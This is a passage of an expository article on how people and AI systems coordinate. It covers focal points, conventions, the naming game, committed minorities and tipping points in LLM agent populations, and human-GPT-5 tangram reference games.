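# Coordination between people and AI systems: conventions, bargaining and mis-prediction

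## What does it mean for a person and an AI system to coordinate?

To coordinate, a person and an AI system must choose actions that fit together, although each controls only its own. A driver and a self-driving car must do this when they reach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, as must a programmer and a coding agent that edit the same files. Each party's result depends on what the other does, so each has to choose partly by predicting the other's actions. The AI systems in this research range from small neural networks that learn a single game to LLM agents, which are large language models that choose the actions or messages in an interaction.

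Predicting another party's choice is harder than predicting the weather, because the other party is predicting too. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) considered a husband and wife who lose each other in a store. Each will go where they expect the other to go, and the reasoning has no natural stopping point. They need to "coordinate predictions", in Schelling's phrase, by each choosing the place that both will recognise as the obvious one. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on the choices of others, has a compact notation for such problems.

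### Three small games

Suppose a person has to collect a parcel from a delivery robot at one of a building's two doors, A or B, and neither can contact the other. In a payoff table, each row is a choice by the person and each column is a choice by the robot. Each cell lists the person's payoff first, then the robot's, which is the score its designers built it to maximise.

| | Robot at A | Robot at B |
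|---|---|---|
| **Person at A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Person at B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a pure coordination game, with the same payoffs as a restaurant example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). The two parties rank every result identically, so each only has to predict which door the other will choose. If the person puts the chance of finding the robot at A at p, going to A has an average payoff of p and going to B has an average payoff of 1 − p, so A is the better choice whenever p is above one half. The choice that scores highest against a given partner is called a best response. In a longer interaction, each party chooses a policy, which is a rule that gives its action, or the chance of each action, in every situation.

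Now suppose the person works near door A and the robot's next delivery is near door B. Game theorists call this situation the Battle of the Sexes, after an old story about a couple choosing an evening out.

| | Robot at A | Robot at B |
|---|---|---|
| **Person at A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Person at B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both still prefer meeting at either door to missing each other, but they disagree about which door is better. Each therefore has to predict whether the other will insist or give way. The person should go to A if the chance of finding the robot there is above one third. The robot should go to A only if the chance of finding the person there is above two thirds. This is also a small bargaining problem, because both parties prefer any of several agreements to none but rank those agreements differently. The disagreement point is what each party gets without an agreement, which is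 0 here.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has a different structure. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, two academics swap houses for a sabbatical, and each can look after the other's house (cooperate) or leave it in a mess (defect).

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **One cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **One defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The encyclopedia prints 0, 0 in the last cell, but the more usual 1, 1, used here, makes defecting strictly better whatever the other does. Both academics prefer two tidy houses to two messy ones, but each gains by defecting, that is, by not cleaning. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p and defecting yields 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 at every value of p, so in a single round even a perfect prediction of the other's choice doesn't change which option is better. Prediction starts to matter when the same two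 expect to swap again, because an academic who leaves a mess this summer may get one in return next summer.

### Why knowing the equilibria is not enough

An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that theorists care about equilibria because if everyone expected any other outcome, at least one player would have reason to act differently than expected. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, in which both players defect, so the concept gives a single prediction for that game.

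The parcel game has three equilibria: both sides go to A, both go to B, or each tosses a coin and they meet half the time. Knowing this doesn't tell a person which door to walk to, because the right door is whichever one the robot goes to. The problem gets harder with more options. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two agents each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they match. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, 100 match. Each of those is an equilibrium, and blind guessing succeeds one time in a hundred.

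Myerson recounts how the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten worked for years to find a rule that would pick out one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. With the two doors, such a rule can do no better than the coin toss, because the payoffs are the same for A and B. Even when one equilibrium is better, players may not reach it. In Myerson's example, two people can each be friendly or aggressive. Each gets 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive, while a friendly person who meets an aggressive one gets 0. Both matching combinations are equilibria. Where everybody expects aggression, a person who switches to being friendly alone drops from 20 to 0.

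Schelling argued that people coordinate by using details that the payoffs leave out. A focal point is an option that players pick without talking because it stands out to all of them. He asked an informal sample of people to name heads or tails, with a prize for matching a partner, and 36 chose heads while 6 chose tails. When he asked where and when they would try to meet someone in New York with no prior arrangement, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. Many of them lived around New Haven, and its trains to Grand Central may explain their choice of station. This fits Schelling's view that what stands out depends on who the players are and what they know about each other.

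Focal points can help people coordinate even when they prefer different outcomes. In another version of heads or tails, matching on heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, and matching on tails paid the reverse. Heads was still chosen by 16 of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's, so most of the B's accepted the smaller prize. If everyone had gone for the $3, nobody would have won anything. But Schelling's counts imply that two players drawn at random would match about 58% of the time in this version, down from about 75% when their interests were the same. Tossing coins would give 50%. The samples are small and Schelling called them unscientific, so the direction of the drop is more reliable than its size.

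When the same situation keeps coming up, the parties can rely on precedent instead. The philosopher David Lewis based his 1969 account of convention on this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his conditions. A regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it; everyone expects everyone else to conform; everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions; everyone prefers general conformity so long as at least all but one conform; and everyone would have the same preference about some incompatible regularity if people followed that one instead. All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right is an example, because driving on the left would have worked as well.

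Few human customs meet such a strict test, and a neural network's habits are even less likely to. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists. Members of an isolated society, for example, might believe their language is the only possible one. His weaker notion suits AI systems better because it doesn't depend on what they know about alternatives. In practice, researchers call a pattern of behaviour a convention, however it arose, if other patterns would also work and the parties follow this one because they expect each other to.

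### Miscoordination and conflict

An agent's partner model is its expectation of how its partner will act. It can be explicit, like the probability p, or implicit in a policy that only works with certain partners. A mis-prediction is a partner model that differs from how the partner acts, and it is mutual when both sides act on wrong predictions of each other. For example, in the two-door case with different preferences, the person expects the robot to insist on B, so the person yields and walks to B. The robot's policy is based on the person insisting on A, so the robot rolls to A. Each action would be a best response if the prediction behind it were right, but both predictions are wrong, so both get 0.

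Whether such a failure has to do with prediction or with incentives depends on the two parties' goals. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "miscoordination" only for parties that have the same goal but fail to fit their actions together. They use "conflict" for parties with different goals who end up with one result when another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. This sense of "conflict" is broad enough to include two academics who both come home to a mess, even if they never argue. "The same goal" is narrow, so two agents that both want a prize only one can win have symmetric goals rather than identical ones.

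Missing each other at the doors is therefore miscoordination if neither side cares which door they use. If each side prefers a different door, the failure falls between miscoordination and conflict, because their goals differ but most of the loss still comes from wrong predictions. Hammond and colleagues allow that miscoordination can also occur when interests overlap heavily without being identical. Two people rarely share exactly the same goal (teammates may each want to score the winning point), though designers can give two AI systems exactly the same goal. A person and an AI assistant share a goal only to the extent that the score used to train the assistant matches what the person wants.

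Hammond and colleagues demonstrate miscoordination with a driving experiment. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, now a very old language model, on the American practice of moving right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on the Indian practice of moving left. Pairs of unspecialised models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes. The specialised pair failed in 31 of 40, though each model was following a good rule. The experimenters created the clash deliberately, so the 77.5% failure rate does not estimate how often real vehicles would block an ambulance. The experiment does show that two competent models can still fail to coordinate.

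The same report predicts that miscoordination will shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, but that greater capability could make conflict worse. The prediction about miscoordination is easy to believe when the parties can talk, because if both want the same thing, one can announce a door and the other has no reason to doubt it. It is less clear when they cannot talk. Aharon and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not make OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B better at matching others' choices. The model often produced elaborate arguments and then picked the first option on a randomly ordered list.

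### Partners in training and partners in tests

Many game-playing AI systems learn by self-play, in which an agent trains with a copy of itself as partner or opponent. Self-play worked very well in chess and Go, where the players' interests are directly opposed. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains that equilibria in such games are interchangeable, so a player can take their part from any of them and lose nothing. Cooperative games lack this property. In the parcel game, for example, the delivery is missed if one party plays its part of the A equilibrium and the other plays its part of the B equilibrium.

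Cross-play means testing an agent with a partner that learned separately. Suppose agents are trained on the parcel game in many separate runs, and half the runs settle on door A and half on door B. Every agent scores a perfect 1 with a copy of itself. When agents from different runs are paired at random, the average falls to about one half, even though no agent has become worse at the game.

Zero-shot coordination is coordination with a partner never met before. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) uses the term strictly, for partners trained separately by the same method. Ad hoc teamwork is broader and covers unfamiliar partners of any kind, including people. Many papers use "zero-shot" loosely for both. People are not produced by an AI system's training method, so a first meeting between a person and an AI system is ad hoc teamwork. A high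 zero-shot score in the strict sense therefore does not show that an agent can work with people. Because sessions with people are slow and expensive, researchers often substitute a human proxy, a program trained to play like people. They usually start with behavioural cloning, which trains a model to copy recorded human actions.

### Overcooked and Hanabi

Much of the evidence comes from two games in which the players win or lose together, so the games measure miscoordination and can reveal little about conflict.

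Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a research version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 time steps, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area, which earns the team a reward of 20. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. Carroll and colleagues scored teams by the reward they collected in 400 steps. Some later versions use other recipes, such as the tomato soup in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021).

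The players have to fit together on two levels, as *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) points out. They need to divide the jobs, so that two cooks do not both fetch a dish for one soup, and they need to keep out of each other's way. The five standard kitchens stress these demands differently:

- Cramped Room is so tight that the cooks easily collide.
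- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a shorter route to different jobs, so a good team splits the work accordingly.
- Coordination Ring makes both travel around a loop between opposite corners.
- Forced Coordination separates them, and neither can deliver a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit rewards passing onions across a counter instead of carrying them round it, which is not obvious at first.

Researchers still use these kitchens. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports separate scores for cross-play and for play with human proxies in each of the five.

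Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who see everyone's cards except their own. Bard and colleagues proposed it as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. Together the players try to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5. On their turn a player does one of three things:

- They give a hint, pointing out all of another player's cards of one colour or one number. This uses up one of the team's eight information tokens.
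- They discard a card and draw a new one, which recovers a token.
- They play a card. If it does not come next on its stack, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the players lose their third life, or one round after the deck runs out. Each card on a stack is worth one point, so the maximum score is 25. Dizdarević and colleagues released 1,858 two-player games between people, with an average score of 23.37.

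Players can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out the colour and number of every card they need to play. Good teams therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. If a player is told that one card is red when the red 1 would be useful, they can infer that it is the red 1, because their partner had little other reason to mention it. Agents that learn together may settle on codes that no newcomer could guess. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable.

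Scores from different Hanabi papers are not always comparable. Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores 0, but much of the early research counted the cards the team had successfully played by then. A team that had played 20 cards would score 0 under the published rules and 20 under the other method. *The Convention Gap* (2026) records both scores for its games between AI systems.

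## How do conventions form when nobody sets them?

Experienced Hanabi partners use conventions that aren't in the rulebook, and nobody set most everyday conventions either. Theorists have offered three main accounts of how conventions form: people pick the option that stands out, repeat what worked before, or adapt gradually to the partners they happen to meet. All three processes can operate at once, but the accounts differ on which convention will prevail.

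### Salience, precedent and adaptation

Schelling's focal points explain how strangers can make matching choices on the first attempt. Besides the coin and the meeting in New York, he asked people to name a letter or a number that a partner would also name. The most common answers, according to a project page from UC San Diego, were "a" and "1". On this account, predicting which option people will choose requires knowing something about them. Aharon and colleagues use a list of features that tend to make an option stand out. It may be the only one with some property, the only one without it, the centre of a symmetrical set, or the largest or smallest. The list narrows the options but doesn't determine which one people will choose. Among the numbers from 1 to 100, people often choose 1, 50 or 100, and the list doesn't rank an extreme above a midpoint.

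Lewis's account adds precedent as a special source of salience, since a solution stands out when people have used it before. In his best-known example, the telephone exchange in Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people called back, both got a busy signal, and if both waited, the call stayed disconnected. Residents settled on a rule that the original caller calls back, though the opposite rule would have worked equally well. Because precedent makes a solution stand out, whichever pattern happens to succeed early is likely to last, and an outsider who knows only the payoffs can't predict which one it will be.

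In *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), the economist Peyton Young modelled players who know much less about past play. In each period, a few members of a large population meet to play a coordination game. Each looks up a random sample of recent plays and chooses the best response to it. Occasionally a player makes an error and chooses at random.

Errors can determine which convention people settle on. For example, two people may each choose between an old file format and a new one. The new format is better if both use it, but the old one is safer because it still has some value if the other person switches.

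| | Other uses new | Other uses old |
|---|---|---|
| **One uses new** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **One uses old** | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |

If a share p of the sampled plays used the new format, its average payoff is 4p, and the old format's is 2p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − p. The new format is better only when p is above three fifths. Suppose each player samples nine plays. When everyone uses the new format, four stray uses of the old one in a sample are enough to make a player switch, but when everyone uses the old format, it takes six stray uses of the new one. If one play in a hundred is an error, six errors together are roughly 10,000 times rarer than four. In the long run, the population therefore uses the old format nearly all the time, although everyone would get a higher payoff with the new one.

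Young proved a general version of this for two-player games with two options each. When errors are very rare and samples are small enough, the convention that takes more errors to upset prevails almost all the time in the long run. Reaching it can take extremely long, however, and over a shorter period the population stays with whatever convention it started from, much as Lewis would expect. If the options have equal payoffs, as with driving on the left or the right, Young's model favours neither.

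### The naming game, step by step

The minimal naming game is simpler still, since its players have no payoffs to compare and make no errors. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) describe the rules in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Each player has a list of words for the same object, and every list starts empty. At each step, a speaker and a hearer are chosen at random.

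- The speaker offers a random word from their own list, or invents one if the list is empty.
- If the hearer already has the word, the exchange succeeds, and both players delete every other word from their lists.
- If the hearer doesn't have it, the exchange fails and the hearer adds it.

Here is one possible run with four players.

| Step | Speaker to hearer | Word | Result | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
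|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana to Ben | zib | fails | zib | zib | – | – |
| 2 | Cleo to Dan | tok | fails | zib | zib | tok | tok |
| 3 | Ben to Cleo | zib | fails | zib | zib | tok, zib | tok |
| 4 | Dan to Ana | tok | fails | zib, tok | zib | tok, zib | tok |
| 5 | Cleo to Ana | zib | succeeds | zib | zib | zib | tok |
| 6 | Ana to Dan | zib | fails | zib | zib | zib | tok, zib |
| 7 | Dan to Ben | zib | succeeds | zib | zib | zib | zib |

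After step 4, "tok" and "zib" are equally common. At step 5 Cleo has both words and picks "zib" by chance. If she had picked "tok", Ana would have recognised that too, and "tok" would have led by three players to one. Once all four lists hold the same single word, no later exchange can introduce another, so the convention is permanent. No player was trying to establish a common word for the group, and each saw only one other player's word at a time.

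Because the rules are the same for every word, each word starts with an equal chance of becoming the convention, unless the players prefer one, even slightly. When Ashery and colleagues simulated the game with two words and biased the players towards one of them, the whole population soon converged on it, and a stronger bias sped this up.

People behave broadly as the game predicts. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli (2015) ran it online with groups of 24 or more people. In each round, a participant and an anonymous partner saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Participants knew nothing about the wider group, yet a single name took over when partners changed at random across the whole group.

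### How a minority can overturn a convention

Even when nobody has a reason to abandon a convention on their own, a few people who refuse to follow it may overturn it. Researchers call the smallest committed group that can do this the critical mass, and it can be far less than half the population.

Suppose everyone in a large group uses an old word until a minority starts using a new one and never gives it up. Everybody else uses whichever word most of their last five partners used. If the committed minority makes up a quarter of the group, about 10% of the others will by chance meet at least three of its members in five meetings and switch. About 33% of the group then uses the new word, so more people hear it from most of their partners. Its share rises to 40%, then 49%, then 61%, until nobody uses the old word. If the committed minority is only a tenth of the group, fewer than 1% of the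 others switch at first, and the new word levels off at about 11%. Under this rule, the critical mass needed to replace the old word is between 16% and 17% of the group. A different rule or a longer memory would change this threshold.

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured how large a minority must be to replace an established convention. They placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30, where random pairs earned money for typing the same name. After a group had established a name, confederates of the experimenters joined and used the same alternative name at every turn. Groups kept their name when confederates made up less than about a quarter of the group and mostly abandoned it when the share was a quarter or more. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural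 distributions*, puts the threshold between 21% and 25% of the group.

That figure comes from one experiment, in which the participants had little reason to care which name was adopted. In theoretical models it ranges from 10% to 40%, according to Ashery and colleagues. For conventions outside the laboratory, they cite estimates of 30% to 40% for gender in corporate leadership, and cases in which 0.3% of a population set off a large linguistic or social change.

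### Populations of LLM agents

Ashery and colleagues adapted the game for groups of only LLM agents. In each interaction, two agents picked a letter at the same time from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt showed each agent its last five interactions but never mentioned a wider population, and the experimenters reshuffled the list for each agent in every interaction.

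Each population consisted of 24 copies of one model, and all four models date from 2023 or 2024. Every population settled on a single letter. Three of the models (Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) did so by about the fifteenth round, and the older Llama-2-70b took longer. Populations also reached consensus with as many as 200 agents and with all 26 letters on the list.

Some letters won more often than others, whereas in the classical game each should be equally likely to win. This was partly due to individual bias. When agents with an empty memory could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose "A", and so did the population. But some populations favoured one option even when the individual agents had no detectable preference at the start, which Ashery and colleagues call collective bias.

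They traced its origin in Llama-3.1-70B using two letters, Q and M. In their first interaction, agents chose M 50.8% of the time. They nearly always kept a letter that had just matched and dropped one that had just failed, so choices were still almost balanced in the second interaction. By the third, M's overall share had risen to 56.3%. Agents that had failed twice, and had just seen a partner use M, then chose M 84.8% of the time. If the partner had just used Q instead, they chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Testing an agent without a history can't reveal this asymmetry, because it lies in how the agent responds to past interactions. Each further round gives agents more successes with M to remember.

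The same asymmetry affects how easily a committed minority can overturn a convention. Ashery and colleagues started populations from full consensus on one of the two letters, then added agents that always used the other. The critical mass needed to flip the population ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was in place. The 2% was one agent in a population of 48 running Llama-3-70B. Llama-3.1-70B populations abandoned the weaker letter even without committed agents. It therefore makes little sense to cite a single critical mass for LLM agents, as people cite 25% for human groups.

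### Are the agents negotiating?

Descriptions of the naming game are easy to find online, so a language model may have learned during training how the experiment usually ends. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg (2025) argued in *Emergent LLM Behaviors Are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage* that the published results can't rule this out. Ashery and colleagues had repeated their tests with reworded prompts and random strings in place of letters, and a biased consensus still formed. That makes it unlikely that the agents were recalling particular letters from an earlier study, but it doesn't rule out that they were recalling how the experiment generally unfolds.

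Agents trained without human text avoid the problem. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks from scratch on a related game. A speaker names one object in a scene, the listener has to point to it, and each then updates only its own network. The populations developed shared words without a central controller. However, the listener was trained partly to imitate the speaker's choice of word, so the designers had built in much of the pressure to agree.

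Bin Tareaf's benchmark, released in August 2026, examined how LLM agents come to agree. It ran twelve open-weight models, all small enough for a single consumer graphics card, through a version of the naming game with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five interactions. A run counted as reaching a convention once at least 95% of the last 50 interactions had matched. Ten of the twelve models usually reached one, and six did so at interaction 50, the earliest point possible under this rule. Bin Tareaf kept full records for five of those six, and in these records all of the first 20 interactions matched on the first name in the list.

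With ten names, random choices would match one time in ten. Bin Tareaf first concluded that the agents were retrieving a convention rather than forming one. But every agent had seen the names in the same order, and the software replaced any unreadable answer with the first name. In a follow-up test, each agent got its own shuffled list. The same five models now needed 75 to 129 interactions to reach a convention, but they still ended on the same name as before, so they shared a preference for the name itself and not only for its position. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached a convention in only two of three runs, after 14 to 24 times as many interactions as with the fixed list.

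Even with shuffled lists, the populations that converged did so faster than the classical naming game, which took a median of 2,076 interactions in Bin Tareaf's runs. The fastest population was about 28 times quicker and the slowest about twice as quick. This is most likely because copies of one model begin with similar leanings, whereas players in the classical game have none. If so, what looks like repeated adaptation is partly salience, which is very strong here because all the players are the same. The exact ratios should be treated with some caution, because Ashery and colleagues, using older and mostly larger models and their own version of the classical game, found that the game's success rate closely tracked that of their LLM populations.

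Whether these populations reach agreement can also depend on details that should be irrelevant. With one small model, Phi-3, conventions formed in 90% of runs when the prompt described the agent's persona in a sentence and in none when it gave the same persona as a table. Llama-3.1-8B agents never formed a convention in the standard set-up but always did when the prompt made them self-interested.

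Bin Tareaf estimated the critical mass for seven models as the smallest tested minority that overturned the convention in at least half of runs. The estimate was 20% for two models and 30% or more for the other five, so none fell in the human range of 21% to 25%. The true thresholds may be somewhat lower, since they could lie below the tested sizes that succeeded. In two other models, no tested minority, up to 40%, overturned the convention.

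Bin Tareaf also describes one run of the benchmark in detail, chosen as an illustration because it converges. All 24 agents, copies of Qwen3-32B, use the same name until six of them switch to another and never switch back. After 162 interactions, the other 18 have adopted the new name. The run is not evidence that LLM agents share the human threshold of 25%, even though six is 25% of 24. The estimated critical mass for Qwen3-32B is 20%.

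### Who meets whom

In all of these LLM experiments, any agent could meet any other. Members of real groups have neighbours, and some have far more contacts than others. Passaro, Flint and colleagues studied the effect of this structure in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (October 2026). Querying a language model for every interaction would cost too much in a large population, so they used lookup tables extracted from four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4). For every possible memory of the last five interactions, a table gives the probability that the model picks each of two words. This let them simulate populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents.

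For three of the four models, consensus came fastest when any agent could meet any other. It came slowest when each agent had only four fixed neighbours, taking up to twelve times as long. Small neighbourhoods can settle on their own word and keep using it while others use a different one. More neighbours reduce the delay. When each agent had 16, no QwQ-32B population took more than 1.8 times as long as a fully mixed one.

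The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With 100,000 agents choosing between "she" and "he", "she" won every run when all agents could meet, and "he" won every run when each had four neighbours. With Llama, populations never agreed on "young" or "old" when all agents could meet, but always did on the sparse, even networks. This agreement disappeared when the experimenters kept reshuffling the neighbours, so it depended on agents meeting the same partners repeatedly.

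People seem to find it harder than simulated agents do to form conventions in sparse networks. Passaro and colleagues note that in Centola and Baronchelli's experiment, no global convention emerged when participants were arranged in a ring or had four random contacts each. But the comparison isn't fair, because the human groups could type any name they liked and had a few dozen rounds at most, whereas the simulated agents had only two words to choose from and up to 100,000 rounds.

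Network position mattered most for committed minorities. On a network of 10,000 agents with a few highly connected hubs, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they sat at random positions, and 35% when they had the fewest contacts. A committed agent at a hub takes part in many more interactions, so it shows its word to many more partners. In some Llama populations where the weaker word was the convention, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to change it. At least in a game where only matching is at stake, someone could change a convention among AI agents by placing a few committed agents in well-connected positions, without hacking or deceiving any of the others.

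### Do language models find the same things salient as people?

Agents meeting for the first time have no history to learn from, as they would in repeated play. To see whether language models share people's focal points, Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city's set has 14 questions. The instructions come in three versions: pick an option, guess what a partner picked, or coordinate with a partner.

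The score is the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. With five options, random choice scores about 1 and perfect agreement scores 5. People scored barely above 1 when they simply picked an option, because tastes differ. When they tried to coordinate, they averaged 1.85 in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham.

The main comparison pools answers from seven open-weight models. They agreed with each other more than people did when simply picking, which fits Bin Tareaf's finding of strong shared leanings. Once the task was to guess or coordinate, the advantage shrank. The models remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly beat them on the Nottingham ones. Pairing models from the same family raised the scores. (The paper's text and its table of scores disagree about whether that was enough to beat people in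 Nottingham.)

Individual questions show where the models went wrong:

- Offered five times of the week, people who were trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night. The models split between two answers.
- Offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize, people converged on money and scored 4.33. The models most often said chocolate and scored 2.71.
- Offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly guessed that a partner would choose 2000, with 1981 next. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

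A prime number stands out in a list of years only to someone who checks for primes. Aharon and colleagues conclude that people draw on shared cultural knowledge, while the models rely on structural features such as an option's position or its place in the middle of a set. The researchers' explanations of particular human answers are partly guesswork, because the original participants gave their choices but not their reasons. The standard prompt also told each model that its partner was another LLM. This matters because choosing the first item on a list is a poor way to match a person but may be a reasonable way to match a copy of oneself. It failed here because the experimenters had shuffled the lists.

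Changing the prompt often helped. When the prompt placed the model in Nottingham with a human partner from the same city, the average score rose to the human level or above. On the question about times of the week, it reached 4.74, and nearly every answer was Saturday night. So the models had the relevant cultural knowledge but did not use it without a cue. The cue can also mislead models. With the Nottingham prompt and a high reasoning setting, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league, but people mostly guessed 2000.

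High scores show that the models agree with each other, not that they agree with people. One question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People who were trying to coordinate favoured Florida and scored 2.88. The models tended to choose whichever option came first, and the cultural prompt made no difference. When the prompt asked for the option most unlike the others, they almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and scored 2.86. The two scores are nearly identical, but a person who chooses Florida and a model that chooses Ontario have failed to coordinate.

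## Do people and AI systems form conventions with each other?

People and language models often pick different focal points, as they did with Florida and Ontario, but a bad first guess matters less if they interact again and can adjust. Psychologists study this adjustment with reference games, in which one player, the director, describes a picture and the other, the matcher, has to find it among similar ones. The pictures have no usual names. Many are tangrams, figures made of flat geometric pieces that can look like a dancer or a rabbit. Two people typically start with long descriptions and end with a short label they both understand, such as "the ice skater". Other labels would have worked as well, so each label is a convention between the two players.

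There are reasons to expect a person and an AI system to form conventions too. A language model can use every earlier message in a conversation, and developers train it on human ratings that favour cooperative answers. But writing long messages doesn't tire a model as it does a person, so the model may have less reason to shorten them. It also may not interpret a shape as a dancer when a person does.

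### Fifty rounds with the same partner

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies, and mixed pairs. Each pair worked with one grid of ten tangrams for 50 rounds. In each round, the director described a figure in a single message and the matcher clicked on one. Both then saw the correct figure and the matcher's choice, and swapped roles for the next round. The pair described each figure once in every block of ten rounds. The researchers kept data from 109 students, who didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI system. GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting with the same instructions as the students, plus some on formatting.

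| Pair | Accuracy, start to end | Words per description | Shared wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | highest throughout |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | about 30 at the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |

The mixed pairs were right more often than the 10% expected from random clicking, so they did communicate. They improved on all three measures, but their final accuracy was below that of human pairs at the start.

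"Shared wording" compares successive descriptions of the same figure by dividing the number of words found in both by the number of different words found in either. If "ice skater with leg up" becomes "ice skater", the score is 2 out of 5, or 0.4, even though the new label adds no words. People therefore scored lower for shortening their labels, while the copies of GPT-5 could score well more easily because they hardly shortened theirs.

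GPT-5 could evidently form conventions with itself. Two copies began about as badly as a mixed pair but reached 86% in the second block. Most of that gain must have come from the interaction, because they would have scored well immediately if they had interpreted the figures the same way from the start. GPT-5 scored 99% in self-play and about 70% with people.

Human pairs described a figure by analogy 68% of the time, while 5% of descriptions between copies of GPT-5 were purely analogical. Most of the copies' other descriptions listed shapes and positions, with or without an analogy. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short label that GPT-5 did not adopt. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people, which slowed the usual process of shortening a description into a label.

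A director should keep more of a description's words after it has worked than after it has failed. People did this whether their partner was a person or an AI, and GPT-5 did it with another copy of itself. But when GPT-5 described figures to a person, Jones and colleagues found no reliable difference between how much of the wording it kept after success and after failure.

### Making the model write like a person

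The second experiment tested whether GPT-5's style was causing the trouble. Jones and colleagues wrote a prompt that told the model to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They compared 39 mixed pairs using this prompt with 39 mixed pairs using the original prompt and 32 pairs of people.

With the new prompt, messages in mixed pairs became about as short as those between people, with a similar mix of analogies and geometry. GPT-5 also began to reuse more of a description after it had worked. Accuracy improved over the original prompt, though the gain was only just statistically significant, and shared wording did not reliably increase. Mixed pairs still did clearly worse than human pairs on both accuracy and shared wording.

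So long, geometric messages can't be the whole explanation, and neither can a failure to build on earlier success. Nor can a general inability to combine brevity with accuracy, because two copies of GPT-5 with the new prompt used short, stable labels and were highly accurate. (That last comparison was not part of the plan the researchers had registered in advance.)

Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar ways of interpreting the figures before they can build on each other's labels, which would make the ability to form conventions a property of the pair rather than of either partner alone. For example, "leaping dancer" is an excellent label if the partner also sees a dancer, but a poor one if the partner sees a bird.

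The prompt could also explain the result. The researchers refined it by running games between copies of GPT-5, so they selected for messages that looked human rather than messages that people understood. The prompt also made the model shorten its descriptions on a schedule, whereas two people usually drop words once they have some evidence that the shorter version will work. A director who cuts a description to two words before the matcher has understood it may fail even if both see the figure the same way.

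### Why similar experiments gave different results

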